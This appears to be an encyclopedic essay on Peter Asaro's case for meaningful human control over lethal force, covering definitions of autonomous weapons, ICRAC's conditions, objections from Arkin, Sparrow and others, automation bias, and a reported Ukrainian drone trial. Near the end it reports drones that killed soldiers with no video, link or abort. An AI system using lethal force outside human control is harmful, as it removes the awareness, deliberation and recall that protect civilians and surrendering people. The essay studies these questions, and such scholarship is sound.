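# Peter Asaro's argument for meaningful human control over lethal force

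## Asaro's claim and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon system selects targets and starts using force against them without a specific human decision. Much of the debate over such systems concerns "meaningful human control", the requirement that people actually direct the use of force rather than merely approve what a machine proposes. States and scholars still dispute exactly what that requires. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York, argues that no machine may decide to kill and that a human being must judge every use of lethal force.

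Asaro trained in philosophy and computer science and worked on artificial intelligence before he turned to the ethics of military robots. In September 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a scholars' group, with Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow. In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) the four called for a discussion of arms control for military robots, and they put a prohibition of armed autonomous systems on the list of things to discuss. They did not yet demand a treaty. That came in July 2014, when ICRAC (2014) declared that the discussion had begun and called for a legally binding ban. (The group is separate from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the ICRC, which also figures largely in this debate.)

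### The norm

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, an article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Asaro (2012) proposed that a treaty should rest on the single principle that nobody may take a human life without an informed and considered human decision "in each and every use of force". An operator who approves a strike without knowing what is on the ground has not made an informed decision, and one who has two seconds to respond has hardly made a considered one. "Each and every" seems to rule out a commander approving a type of target in advance and leaving a machine to find examples. Asaro took that view in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Six experts explain the killer robots debate*, where he held that writing rules into a machine beforehand does not amount to a human decision to kill.

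Asaro also states the principle as a duty not to delegate the authority or capability to start lethal force to a machine or an automated process. The duty falls on individuals and states in peacetime, and on combatants, armed forces and states in war. Because it covers capability, the duty, read literally, forbids an army to field a machine that can kill on its own initiative, even if standing orders forbid anyone to switch that function on. Asaro grounds the duty in the rights to life and due process, and in a requirement of human judgment that he finds implicit in the law of war.

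International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, and whoever decides on an attack must apply three of its principles.

- **Distinction** is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians as such. A soldier may fire on a mortar crew, but not on the farmer who is walking past it.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. A commander who could destroy one parked supply truck only by bringing down a full apartment block must leave the truck alone.
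- **Military necessity** allows only such force as a legitimate military purpose requires, and only within the limits that the law otherwise sets. Blowing up a bridge to stop an advancing column can meet that standard. Burning a village's grain after the enemy has gone, for no military gain, cannot.

### What makes a weapon system autonomous

Asaro defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can target and start using potentially lethal force "without direct human supervision and direct human involvement" in the decision. A few pages later he gives a stricter test, which is whether the system can start lethal force without a specific, deliberate decision to do so by an operator, controller or supervisor. This wording covers more systems, because someone can supervise a machine as it fires, even closely, without having decided anything about the person it shoots.

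Neither wording mentions intelligence. Engineers often distinguish "automated" machines, such as a dishwasher that repeats a fixed routine, from "autonomous" ones, such as a self-driving car that responds to its surroundings, but Asaro's argument depends little on the difference. He writes in *Why the world needs to regulate autonomous weapons, and soon* that the issue is whether and how people delegate the authority to target and engage, not how sophisticated the technology is. A crude gun turret wired to a motion sensor would therefore count as an autonomous weapon, while a very capable image-recognition program that only sends its findings to a human analyst would not.

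Asaro uses the US Air Force's six-step "kill chain" to show where in an attack the delegation happens. The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In ordinary military usage, finding means detecting a possible target, fixing means establishing its location, and tracking means following it as it moves. Targeting means selecting it for attack and choosing the means, engaging means using the weapon, and assessing means checking what the attack did. Software can find, fix and track without breaching Asaro's norm, because those steps only produce information, and assessment comes after the shot. The "target" and "engage" steps include the choice of whom to attack and whether to go through with it. A system is autonomous in Asaro's sense if it automates either of those steps independently of direct human control.

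The word "either" does not fit well with the basic definition, which covers systems that target *and* initiate force. If a program selects the targets but a person presses the button, only the target step is automated, so the basic definition does not cover the system, while the either-step test may. Asaro does not reconcile the two, though he clearly has this case in mind. He describes a poorly trained person in front of a screen that streams a list of targets, and thinks such a person may be no better than an automaton. He considers a human presence necessary but not sufficient, and also requires time, training, information and accountability.

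Military writers usually describe the human's role in different terms. A human is *in the loop* when a person must act before the system uses force, and *on the loop* when the system can proceed by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. Asaro reports that the US military had followed an in-the-loop policy for lethal force, and that by 2012 people were discussing a move to the on-the-loop model, in which one person might oversee several systems at once. By the either-step test, an on-the-loop weapon is autonomous, because a machine that fires unless somebody stops it has automated the engage step. The US Department of Defense classified such systems the same way. Its definition, which Conn (2016) quotes in *Problem defining autonomous weapons*, expressly includes weapons whose human supervisors can override them. Asaro and the Pentagon disagree much more about what to permit than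 about what to call it.

ICRAC later came to think the loop vocabulary was too coarse. ICRAC (2018) welcomed states' move away from it that August. It preferred the Red Cross's focus on "critical functions", meaning the selection and engagement of targets, the same two steps Asaro had singled out.

### Five weapons as tests

Remotely piloted drones such as the Predator and the Reaper are clearly not autonomous weapon systems, because a person makes every targeting and firing decision. They do take off, land and circle a location automatically, and they carry missiles that follow a laser to the target. Asaro explained in a Carnegie Council interview, *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), that the classification does not depend on the aircraft itself. In the early years, campaigners had to ask people to picture a drone and then replace its remote operator with software.

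A land mine is harder to classify. It explodes when someone steps on its pressure plate, and no human has decided anything about that particular person, so it meets the letter of the tighter definition. Its sensor selects a target in much the same thin sense as a targeting program, by firing on whatever matches its trigger, though one could object that a mine only waits. Asaro acknowledges the resemblance by calling mines and other victim-activated traps precursors of autonomous weapon systems, but this leaves their exact status open.

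How much a guided missile automates depends on what the human chose. If a person picks out a building and the missile steers itself there, only the flight is automated. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Richard Moyes of Article 36, an organisation that works on weapons law, described existing weapons that get less specific instructions. They search a fairly small area for the heat shape of an armoured vehicle and strike what they find. A person has approved the area and the kind of object, but the weapon selects the individual vehicle. Asaro counts "certain guided missiles" as precursors without saying which, but weapons of this sort are the ones that make a norm about each and every use of force hard to apply.

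Anti-missile defenses show that the definition alone does not fix the scope of the ban. They can detect an incoming missile and fire at it with no human decision, so they meet or nearly meet the definition. Asaro acknowledged this in the Carnegie Council interview but said that campaigners were not really trying to ban them, because they do not target people, or vehicles and buildings with people inside. So what the system shoots at matters as well as how it decides, which makes sense if the point of the norm is to protect lives from automated decisions. The exemption is narrow, though. iPRAW, an expert panel on the regulation of autonomous weapons, compared a system that intercepts incoming munitions with one that also fires back at their source. Both select and engage targets without human intervention, but only the counterattack calls for someone to understand the situation at the source,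 where there may be a gun crew or a crowded street.

ICRAC's position on vehicles has since changed. In *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, Asaro (2025), speaking for ICRAC at the United Nations, broadly followed a Red Cross proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Under the proposal, regulated systems could automatically target things that are military by nature, such as military vehicles and installations, with humans supervising, but could never target people. ICRAC's answer to the problem that tanks have crews was that targeting a person directly differs morally from targeting a tank and accepting that people inside may die. That is a reason to treat the cases differently, but it does not supply the considered human decision about the crew's lives that the 2012 norm requires.

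In the last test case, a surveillance drone sends images to a computer on another continent, which uses them to launch and direct a missile from a third place without human intervention. Asaro counts this as an autonomous weapon system, and it is his reason for saying "system" and not just "weapon". None of the three components need be unlawful or even unusual. An inspector who looked only at the missile would miss what the norm forbids, which is the link from an automated decision to a weapon.

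Asaro did not expect a definition to settle every case. In the 2012 article, he leaves the detailed language to treaty negotiators and names three borderline examples for them to cover or exempt: reactive armour (explosive plates on a vehicle that blast outward against an incoming projectile), anti-ballistic missile defenses, and supervisory systems. Supervisory systems include the on-the-loop arrangements that appear to fail his own test, so a treaty that exempted them would permit much of what he wants to stop.

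### A rule about decisions

Asaro considers his proposal new in arms control. He argues that earlier treaties dealt with specific weapons and their effects, or with weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. His proposal would govern how people decide to use any weapon. The same missile would be lawful if a person had properly decided on the strike, but not if software had.

The claim to novelty is somewhat overstated. The lawyer Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out in the Future of Life Institute podcast that governments banned chemical weapons, biological weapons and land mines in large part because they feared losing control of them. The law of war already requires states to review new methods of warfare as well as new weapons, and Asaro notes that adding automated targeting to an approved weapon would call for such a review. A treaty whose central prohibition concerns the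 delegation of a decision would still be new.

The natural forum for such a treaty has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty under which a Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade (ICRC, 2026). The CCW works by consensus, so any one state can block a text.

In the Carnegie Council interview, Asaro suggested that negotiators need not define autonomy in technical terms. Under a rule about decisions, each state would instead have to demonstrate how humans control and supervise its weapons. He admitted that verification would be harder than with nuclear arms, which leave an industrial and radiological footprint, because a change in computer code could be enough to alter a system. He still thought verification was possible, and suggested that states could punish proven use, as they do with chemical weapons.

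This is also why ICRAC treats a ban and a control requirement as one demand. Speaking for ICRAC at the CCW meeting in April, the lawyer Thompson Chengeta called them "two sides of the same coin" (ICRAC 2018). Two days later Sharkey, also speaking for ICRAC, explained that a weapon under meaningful human control is no longer an autonomous weapon (ICRAC 2018). If "autonomous" means "lacking meaningful human control", then requiring control of every weapon prohibits autonomous ones, and the choice between the two phrasings is a matter of diplomacy.

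Whether requiring meaningful human control is equivalent to banning autonomous weapons depends on how both terms are defined. Human Rights Watch's *Statement ethical and moral concerns CCW meeting lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018) used the same image of the coin, but on the condition that the control be truly meaningful. Mary Wareham, who then coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes ICRAC, warned on the Future of Life Institute podcast that some states stretch the term to cover good programming or a legal review before deployment. On that reading, a control requirement would prohibit very little. The definition of autonomy matters too. iPRAW held that good design and continued supervision could give people meaningful control over a system that intercepts munitions by itself, which Sharkey's wording rules out. Anyone who defines autonomy by what the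 machine does, rather than by what the human fails to do, can consistently favour control and oppose a total ban.

Campaigners still argue for both parts of the claim. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition of systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, and said that the substance matters more than the exact term.

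Asaro applies his norm beyond the battlefield, to domestic policing, crowd control, border control and the guarding of prisoners. He suggests that similar arguments might hold for automated decisions to arrest, deport or evict people. A treaty limited to armed conflict would not cover those uses. He gave the Carnegie Council the example of tear gas, which the chemical weapons ban prohibits in international armed conflict but which police forces routinely use on crowds. He wants any treaty on autonomous weapons to close that gap from the start, and he thinks national laws may have to deal with private devices such as bodyguard robots.

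## The argument that only humans may decide to kill

Asaro does not number the steps of his argument, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Killing is lawful only if it is not arbitrary, and that takes a considered determination that it is justified.
2. Making that determination means interpreting a situation and weighing values. It is not a matter of sorting people into categories.
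3. Authority to kill can pass only to an agent who can bear responsibility for the killing.
4. Machines are not such agents.

Therefore nobody may delegate the decision to a machine, however well the machine performs.

Asaro needs the first two premises to show that something is still undecided when a commander launches an autonomous weapon. If he relied only on premises 3 and 4, the commander could say that she made the decision herself and the machine merely carried it out, so she delegated nothing.

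### Arbitrary killing and due process

Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing. Asaro argues that unless a human being controls a killing and answers for it, nothing can guarantee that it is not arbitrary. He explains this through due process, which he takes to be the right to question a rule, and whether it fits one's own case, before people who can reason about both. Judges, lawyers, witnesses and juries can notice when a rule written for ordinary cases gives a bad result in an unusual one. A program that replaced them would undermine due process no matter how well it performed, presumably because a defendant would have no person to persuade.

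This argument works well for courts but is much weaker for battlefields, where the target of an air strike gets no hearing even when a human orders it. The law of war also lets soldiers attack enemy combatants for their status alone. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, mention a soldier swimming naked in a river. His enemies may lawfully shoot him, even though he poses no immediate threat and they could easily capture him. In 2009 the ICRC interpreted the law as requiring the least harmful means even against lawful targets, but key states and commentators largely rejected that interpretation. If the law requires no judgment about the swimmer as an individual, a machine that shoots him seems no more arbitrary than a human soldier who does.

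Asaro has a partial answer, because a target's status as a combatant does not settle whether an attack is legitimate. Robert Sparrow, a fellow founder of ICRAC, points out in *Robots and Respect* that an attack on a genuine combatant is still illegitimate if it would kill too many civilians or be needlessly destructive, or if the target is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Each attack therefore does call for a determination, but only about its circumstances. Nobody has to ask whether a particular soldier's death is deserved or even useful, so the determination involves nothing like the due process of a courtroom. Speaking for ICRAC in May 2025, Asaro allowed that one could argue that infantry on foot are military objects in law, just as tanks are, but he objected to targeting them on moral grounds.

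Human rights law may not support Asaro's argument much in combat. When it conflicts with the law of war, the International Court of Justice gives priority to the more specific body of rules, which on a battlefield is usually the law of war. Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that human rights law could still apply because the law of war does not address human control. Some scholars think it already fills a similar gap in wartime data protection. Shany and Shereshevsky are unsure that states would accept this. The UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, said in 2019 that nobody should field autonomous weapons without first establishing that their use conforms to the right to life, but it did not say that their use violates that right.

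Asaro nonetheless holds that existing law already implicitly requires human judgment. A post on ICRAC's website, *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, presents human control as a new principle that existing law does not state and may not imply. The post's position is easier to defend, because so much in the law depends on a person's status.

### Judgment and the better machine

Asaro's main example of interpretation is the ICRC's guidance on civilians who fight. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the guidance sets three tests for whether an act counts as direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects ("threshold of harm"). It must cause the harm in one step, or be an integral part of an operation that does ("direct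 causation"). And its purpose must be to support one side to the detriment of the other ("belligerent nexus").

Suppose a shopkeeper shoots at soldiers who are looting his shop and threatening his family. He meets the tests of harm and causation, but he is defending himself against violence that the law prohibits, so there is no belligerent nexus and he remains protected. If he fires the same shot to help a rebel unit down the street, he becomes a lawful target, even though a camera might record much the same scene.

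Asaro stresses that the ICRC calls these tests guidelines, because they guide a moral agent through layers of interpretation. The passage he quotes says that the three tests together permit a "reliable distinction", which is a more optimistic view than his. In any case, the difficulty of a judgment does not show that machines can never make it. Asaro makes a more fundamental point about proportionality, which is that neither the lives at risk nor the military objectives have a fixed value, because the act of judging partly sets the values. Engineers can test whether a program recognises a rifle, but they can check whether it gave a village's well the right weight against a radio mast only by comparing its answer with people's judgments. This is a serious reason for people to set the values, though it does not show that they must do so afresh for every strike.

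The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed equipping weapons with an "ethical governor", software that encodes the law of war and the rules of engagement as constraints and blocks any action that breaks one. If the targeting software selects a truck beside a clinic, for example, the governor can block the strike. Arkin expects such machines to do better than soldiers eventually. According to Sparrow, his reasons are that a robot can accept more risk while it confirms a target, has better sensors, and feels no fear or anger. Arkin's standard is the conduct of human troops, not perfection, and he argues from the attitudes and behaviour of American soldiers in Iraq that this standard is low.

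Sparrow finds the governor inadequate because it does nothing to solve the problem of perception. If the sensors mistake a folded umbrella for a rifle, the governor will allow the shot. Other writers have suggested that the weapon could call a human whenever it is unsure, but Sparrow answers that recognising a hard ethical question takes the same ability as answering it. He also disputes using human soldiers' conduct as the standard. Nobody could excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other soldiers typically kill three. That is true, but commanders also send out human troops knowing that some of them will break the rules, and the civilians nearby may care more about how many people are killed. Sparrow replies that civilians who prefer robots to frightened soldiers are choosing between two threats they did nothing to bring on themselves, and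 that their preference justifies neither.

Asaro replies to Arkin that if a machine can tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, an army should use it to advise the soldier. Remote operation already takes people out of danger, which removes much of the fear and stress behind their mistakes. The benefits Arkin wants therefore don't require letting a machine decide whether to kill.

The reply works where there is time to think and a link to the weapon. Sparrow lists situations where one or the other is missing: submarines that must stay silent, satellites that an enemy has jammed or destroyed, and air combat that turns on seconds. There an adviser is no substitute, and Asaro has to say that the army should forgo the attack. There is a further cost even when the link holds, because a person who can overrule a good machine will sometimes overrule it wrongly. (How people actually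 treat machine advice is a separate matter.)

Asaro's 2012 argument rested partly on what machines could not do. He wrote that AI systems had to be pre-programmed and could learn very little, and that no known algorithm could consider contradictory perspectives on a legal case and draw insight from them. These statements are out of date. As of late 2026, AI systems learn most of what they do from data, and language models routinely set out opposing readings of a legal text and argue for one of them. Asaro also wrote that human judgment exceeds any conceivable computational system, a claim that is no longer safe to rely on.

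Doubts about using autonomous weapons in close combat have lasted better. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have flagged the contradictions, and he wants it to inform such decisions but never to make them. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but says that in ground combat among civilians they "structurally" cannot replace human judgment. Sparrow had drawn a similar distinction years earlier, suggesting that machines hunting tanks, warships or aircraft in a defined area might prove more reliable than people. But in Ramos's story human judgment failed despite excellent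 information, and claims about what AI structurally cannot do have often been wrong.

Asaro says there is "no measure of performance" at which we should accept a machine as a replacement for a human in deciding whether to kill. Neither the failures of today's machines nor future progress in AI can therefore count for or against his principle.

### Whether the commander's responsibility is enough

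Armies delegate authority from the commander-in-chief down to the private. Asaro observes that there is a responsible human at every level, and that an officer who delegates a decision still has a duty to oversee whoever receives it. An officer cannot transfer the obligation that comes with the decision to a machine, because a machine cannot take it on.

The obvious objection is that she has not tried to. She has used a tool and is responsible for using it, just as Asaro holds a driver responsible for switching on cruise control. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with existing ones. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates probably does not know who is there, and a land mine kills whoever steps on it. If she can be the killer in those cases, it is hard to see why she could not be when she launches an autonomous weapon. Sparrow had argued in earlier work that such weapons leave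 a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the machine did. He now suspects that this argument depends on a richer idea of machine autonomy than the debate needs, and that some weapons in development have no agency at all.

This creates a dilemma for premise 3. If the weapon is only a tool, it has received no authority, so a rule about who may receive authority does not apply to it. If it is enough of an agent to receive authority, Asaro has to explain why it could never be enough of one to bear responsibility.

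Asaro's best reply is to distinguish being accountable for a death from deciding to cause it. A court can punish the commander afterwards even if she never considered, before the attack, whether it was justified against these people. With the cruise missile, she could at least consider the building and its surroundings. When she launches a weapon that searches a valley for six hours, the relevant facts may not exist yet, because the truck it finds at dusk may have picked up children since the launch. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz similarly writes that years of scholarship have not resolved the responsibility gap in any way that takes moral responsibility seriously. She traces the word "responsibility" to the idea of answering to another person, which requires seeing those affected as human beings and not as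 data points.

So whether the commander's responsibility is enough depends on how much she can know at launch about what the weapon will hit. Little is undecided at launch when the weapon makes a short flight against a known ship. Asaro therefore has a strong case against weapons that roam widely or for long, but this does not establish his rule about "each and every" use of force.

### Dignity

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn campaigners against relying on the claim that these weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants, because that argument implies the weapons would be acceptable once they can. They advise putting human dignity first. ICRAC's ethics statement of May 2025, which Asaro delivered at the United Nations, takes much the same approach.

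The statement begins with the values that may be at stake in an attack, such as the value of a target to a military operation, of a power station to a town, and above all of the lives at risk. ICRAC holds that such values are not numbers, so any figure a programmer assigns to them is arbitrary. It considers training a system to learn them from data worse, because then nobody has taken responsibility for them. In its view, only a moral agent with experience of human life understands these values, so a life that an algorithm decides to take is taken arbitrarily "by definition". That last step is too quick, because it makes the first premise true by stipulation when the dispute is over whether a careful automated decision has to be arbitrary.

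The argument about targeting people is better. To attack people automatically, a weapon needs a target profile, a digital description of whom to strike. ICRAC says that whoever designs such a weapon "pre-authorizes" the moral judgment to take human lives. The judgment comes before anyone has seen the person, and nobody revisits it. ICRAC adds that the aim of force in war is to remove a threat, while the goal of a machine built to target people is to destroy them. A soldier still has to decide whether to use the permission to kill that the law of war gives. This is a reply to those who could object that the law pre-authorizes killing too, since it makes every enemy combatant a target in advance.

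Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, argued on the ICRC's blog in 2018 that appeals to dignity, including Asaro's, leave the word undefined. If dignity is the value people have because they can choose how to live, then every weapon violates it, since a rifle bullet ends that capacity as surely as an autonomous weapon does. If dignity is instead a high rank that humans hold over other beings, then being killed by something of lower rank might well offend it, but so would being killed by a bear or a virus, which seems absurd. Pop would rather drop the concept until people agree on what it means.

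Amanda Sharkey, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, agrees that they are not unique in offending dignity. She thinks their opponents should use several arguments rather than depend on the one about dignity.

Pop's dilemma assumes that the wrong lies in what happens to the victim. ICRAC places it largely in how the decision to kill is made, and Sparrow shows that this can matter. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead no suffering, but almost everyone considers it a war crime because it expresses contempt for their humanity. Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill expresses a similar contempt. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared attitudes, so he relies on public revulsion at the idea, which he admits makes the case weaker than critics of the weapons might like. Attitudes could change as people get used to such machines.

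Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, takes Asaro as his example of a "Prohibitionist" and argues that dignity can sometimes favour these weapons. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only troops available will probably attack civilians, while a highly advanced autonomous weapon would reliably spare them. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if taking the position would also prevent large-scale abuse of civilians. He also thinks she should choose the machine over well-behaved troops if it is still better at sparing civilians. Contempt towards enemy combatants may be a real wrong, but he ranks it below failing to protect people who have chosen not to fight.

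Asaro would presumably ask why the officer cannot use the machine with a person approving each strike. Kahn's examples omit that option, and they are much less persuasive when it is available. If it is unavailable, an absolute prohibition means accepting civilian deaths that a machine could have prevented, and Asaro appeals to dignity without explaining why that result is more dignified. There is still a real moral reason not to let a machine select people to kill. It applies most clearly to weapons aimed at people, and a large enough saving of lives could outweigh it.

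### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky reach a similar position by a different argument. They accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the law better than people do, but still oppose them. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, could legally have shot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, but he declined because the man looked too much like a fellow creature. An autonomous weapon would apply force wherever the law allows it, so no one could be spared in this way.

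This makes the objection about status support the opponents' case. Because the law lets soldiers kill the swimmer in the river, his life may depend on somebody choosing not to. Soldiers can also choose cruelty. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that the choice itself is what matters, because it lets both sides believe that the outcome is still open, and they treat that belief as part of human dignity. It is less clear that a person hunted by a drone would find much dignity in the theoretical chance that its operator might relent.

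They also claim less than Asaro. They allow that a dramatic reduction in suffering could override their argument, and that the argument would weaken if engineers built machines that held back from killing as people sometimes do, although they see few signs that states plan to. Asaro makes no exception for machines that perform well. Their more limited claim is easier to defend, but it supports a strong presumption against these weapons rather than an absolute ban.

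### Inevitable, one step at a time

Asaro wrote his 2012 article partly in answer to two American law professors, Anderson and Waxman. Their paper *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) held that autonomous weapons would inevitably arrive, "one small step at a time", and that norms should develop just as gradually. They considered a treaty banning the weapons unworkable, and ethically questionable because precise weapons might spare civilians. They also thought the moral objection hard to answer, because it ends in a principle that people either accept or do not.

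Asaro replied that technologies look inevitable only in hindsight. Inventors failed many times to sell the light bulb, and its success depended on someone building electrical utilities. Electric cars had existed for a century without replacing petrol ones. Even if an invention is likely, societies still decide whether to adopt it, and assuming that they will prejudges the question a treaty is meant to settle. A ban also does not have to be completely effective to be useful. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions did not eliminate those weapons, but they made them less profitable to produce and costlier to use.

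On gradual development, Asaro accused Anderson and Waxman of seeming to treat the end result as acceptable because each step towards it had been. He thinks that a series of small steps towards a bad result is a reason to look for a place to stop, and he would stop at meaningful human involvement in each decision to use lethal force. To the objection that his principle is one that people either accept or do not, he says that he derived it from the structure of law. That is his least convincing answer, since the law's tolerance of killing by status counts against it.

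Anderson and Waxman kept their position, and in 2013 they called the march of automation "frankly inevitable" in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Their forecast of gradual automation has held up well. Shany and Shereshevsky wrote in 2025 that fully autonomous weapons were still largely in the future, while several militaries were already using AI to analyse intelligence and recommend targets. But the forecast does not show that anyone should accept the last step to full autonomy. Gradual automation does make Asaro's line between human and machine decisions harder to maintain, because each earlier step can leave a person in place with less to decide. Asaro concedes that shared and supervisory control can blur this line, and he proposes designing weapons so that the human decision stays clear and well informed.

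## What meaningful human control requires

Asaro requires a human presence, time to deliberate, training, information and accountability. A weapon with a human operator can still fail this test, as in his example of the untrained person approving a list of targets.

Accountability cannot make up for a lack of the other three requirements. Asaro observes that people who choose in haste, in ignorance or under extreme stress usually seem less responsible for what follows, even though we still hold them accountable. He concludes that it is irresponsible to design a system that makes such choices likely, so an army cannot meet his standard just by naming an officer to take the blame. He also rejects the argument that a machine is good enough if it matches people under pressure, because an army can always make its officers perform as badly as a machine, and doing so would not justify a lower standard.

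### The conditions of 2019

Speaking for ICRAC at the CCW in March 2019, Asaro offered three conditions as a starting point for treaty negotiations. ICRAC had first proposed them in 2014.

- **Awareness:** a commander or operator has full awareness of the target area for every attack, and can notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning.
- **Deliberation:** a person thinks actively about every attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack might harm.
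- **Abort:** someone can quickly suspend or call off any attack.

These conditions require control to continue after the decision to strike. If an officer carefully approves a strike and a bus then stops beside the target, she no longer controls the strike unless she can find out about the bus and intervene.

The same statement adopted iPRAW's distinction between control in use and control by design. Control in use covers what the operator must do when choosing and attacking a target. Control by design covers the weapon itself, which in ICRAC's view must be *incapable* of operating without meaningful human control. An army can have one without the other. Operators with well-designed targeting software still have little control if their commander rushes them. If a weapon cuts its radio link at launch, even a careful crew cannot make up for that. ICRAC's design standard would forbid a fully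 autonomous mode even if the crew never used it.

### Six hundred targets in one shift

In a hypothetical example, three officers work an eight-hour shift with a decision-support system, software that proposes targets but formally leaves the decision to a person. It sends them 600 proposals. Together they have 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds, to review them. If one officer reviews each target and they all work without breaks, each target gets 144 seconds. If two officers must review every target, each review gets 72 seconds.

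The abort condition may still be met, because it depends mainly on the weapon. The awareness condition probably is not met, because in 144 seconds an officer can look at an image and read why the software picked a building, but she can hardly find out who else is inside. She also stops watching for changes once she turns to the next target.

The officers have too little time to deliberate about many of the targets, though perhaps not all. They might need only a minute to assess a tank in an empty field. If 500 of the targets were that simple, the officers would have more than nine minutes for each of the other 100. But someone has to separate the simple targets from the hard ones, and if the officers leave that to software, they hand over some of the judgments they are there to make.

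Adding a second reviewer is a weak safeguard here because it halves the time for each review, and the second officer may defer to the first. Fewer targets or more officers would help. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, three officers can complete 72 in an eight-hour shift, however many targets the software proposes. Asaro's conditions therefore limit how fast an army may attack, which removes much of the advantage of generating targets quickly.

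In May 2025 Asaro, again speaking for ICRAC, said that this problem had already arisen in current conflicts, where database-driven systems generate target lists faster than people can check whether the targets are lawful. ICRAC also said that a weapon's precision does not make its use discriminate or proportionate. An accurate missile still harms the people in a building that was wrongly listed as a target.

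Even an officer with plenty of time may defer to the software because of automation bias, the tendency to overtrust machines. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, hold that this bias demonstrably gets worse when people can only override decisions a machine has already made. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, cite meta-analyses in which a robot's performance and attributes shaped people's trust more than human or environmental factors did. If targeting officers behave the same way, they will check software less closely the better it performs, and they will have stopped looking for mistakes when a rare one occurs. This is an inference, since trust in a robot doesn't measure how often an officer would approve a bad target. Operators can also trust a system too little, which wastes its abilities and adds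 to their own workload.

Asaro replied to Arkin that a machine with better judgment than a soldier should advise the soldier. Automation bias weakens this reply, because if the soldier never contradicts the machine, the machine is in effect deciding. Keeping the decision formally human therefore achieves less than Asaro's reply suggests, though this is no reason to remove the soldier, who might still catch some errors.

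It may help to have software raise objections to a strike instead of nominating targets, for example by warning that a clinic has opened next door. Ramos similarly suggested that AI might have flagged the contradictions in his intelligence. An officer who trusted such a system too much would sometimes hold fire needlessly, which is usually a less serious mistake than striking wrongly. But she might also take the absence of a warning as permission to strike, so excessive trust would still be a problem.

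### What counts as one use of force

Asaro requires a human decision in "each and every use of force", which could mean each shot, each target, each attack or each operation. His wording suggests he means each target, at least where people may die, because he asks for a decision "regarding those lives". ICRAC's 2019 statement applies its three conditions to attacks, but it also calls for a human assessment of all targets.

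In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper, Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes argue that humans must have meaningful control over each individual attack. The law of war places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that a commander close to the fighting must judge each attack separately, so a general's order for a whole campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not begin another attack without a new human order.

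One attack can involve several targets, and the law does not say exactly how far apart they may be or how long the attack may last. As weapons travel over wider areas, armies could interpret "attack" so broadly that a single order covers a whole region. Roff and Moyes want the requirement of human control to prevent this, but because they apply it to attacks, it can do so only if states also agree to limit an attack's area and duration.

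The smaller units are impractical for an anti-missile gun on a warship, because an officer cannot approve every round and may have only seconds for each incoming missile. She can check the area for airliners before switching the gun on, and she can switch it off again. If the relevant unit is the attack, switching the gun on after that check could count as a considered decision about one salvo. If it is the operation, the gun might stay on for a month's patrol, and a check on the first morning would not cover air traffic in the third week.

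A reported Ukrainian trial is much harder to defend. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* that drones in "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers without human direction. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024, and treats the report as unconfirmed. According to the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), the trial involved ten drones, which killed at least two combatants. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the drones sent back no video and had no communication link, and that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. Much of this account rests on a manufacturer's word, but the arrangement he describes is technically simple and makes a good test.

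The trial fails if each target needs a decision, because nobody made one about the particular soldiers who died. Somebody did make a decision about the attack as a whole, since releasing ten drones over one area looks like a single attack, and the crew may have deliberated carefully before launch. But the trial fails the awareness and abort conditions either way, because without video or a link the crew could not notice a change or call the drones back.

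The drones differed from artillery in that they searched an area and the software identified the targets. Gunners who shell a trench often cannot see who is in it and cannot recall a shell, but they choose where it goes, and it arrives soon afterwards. Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones found in the area "will be dead". That would include a soldier who was trying to surrender, whom the law protects.

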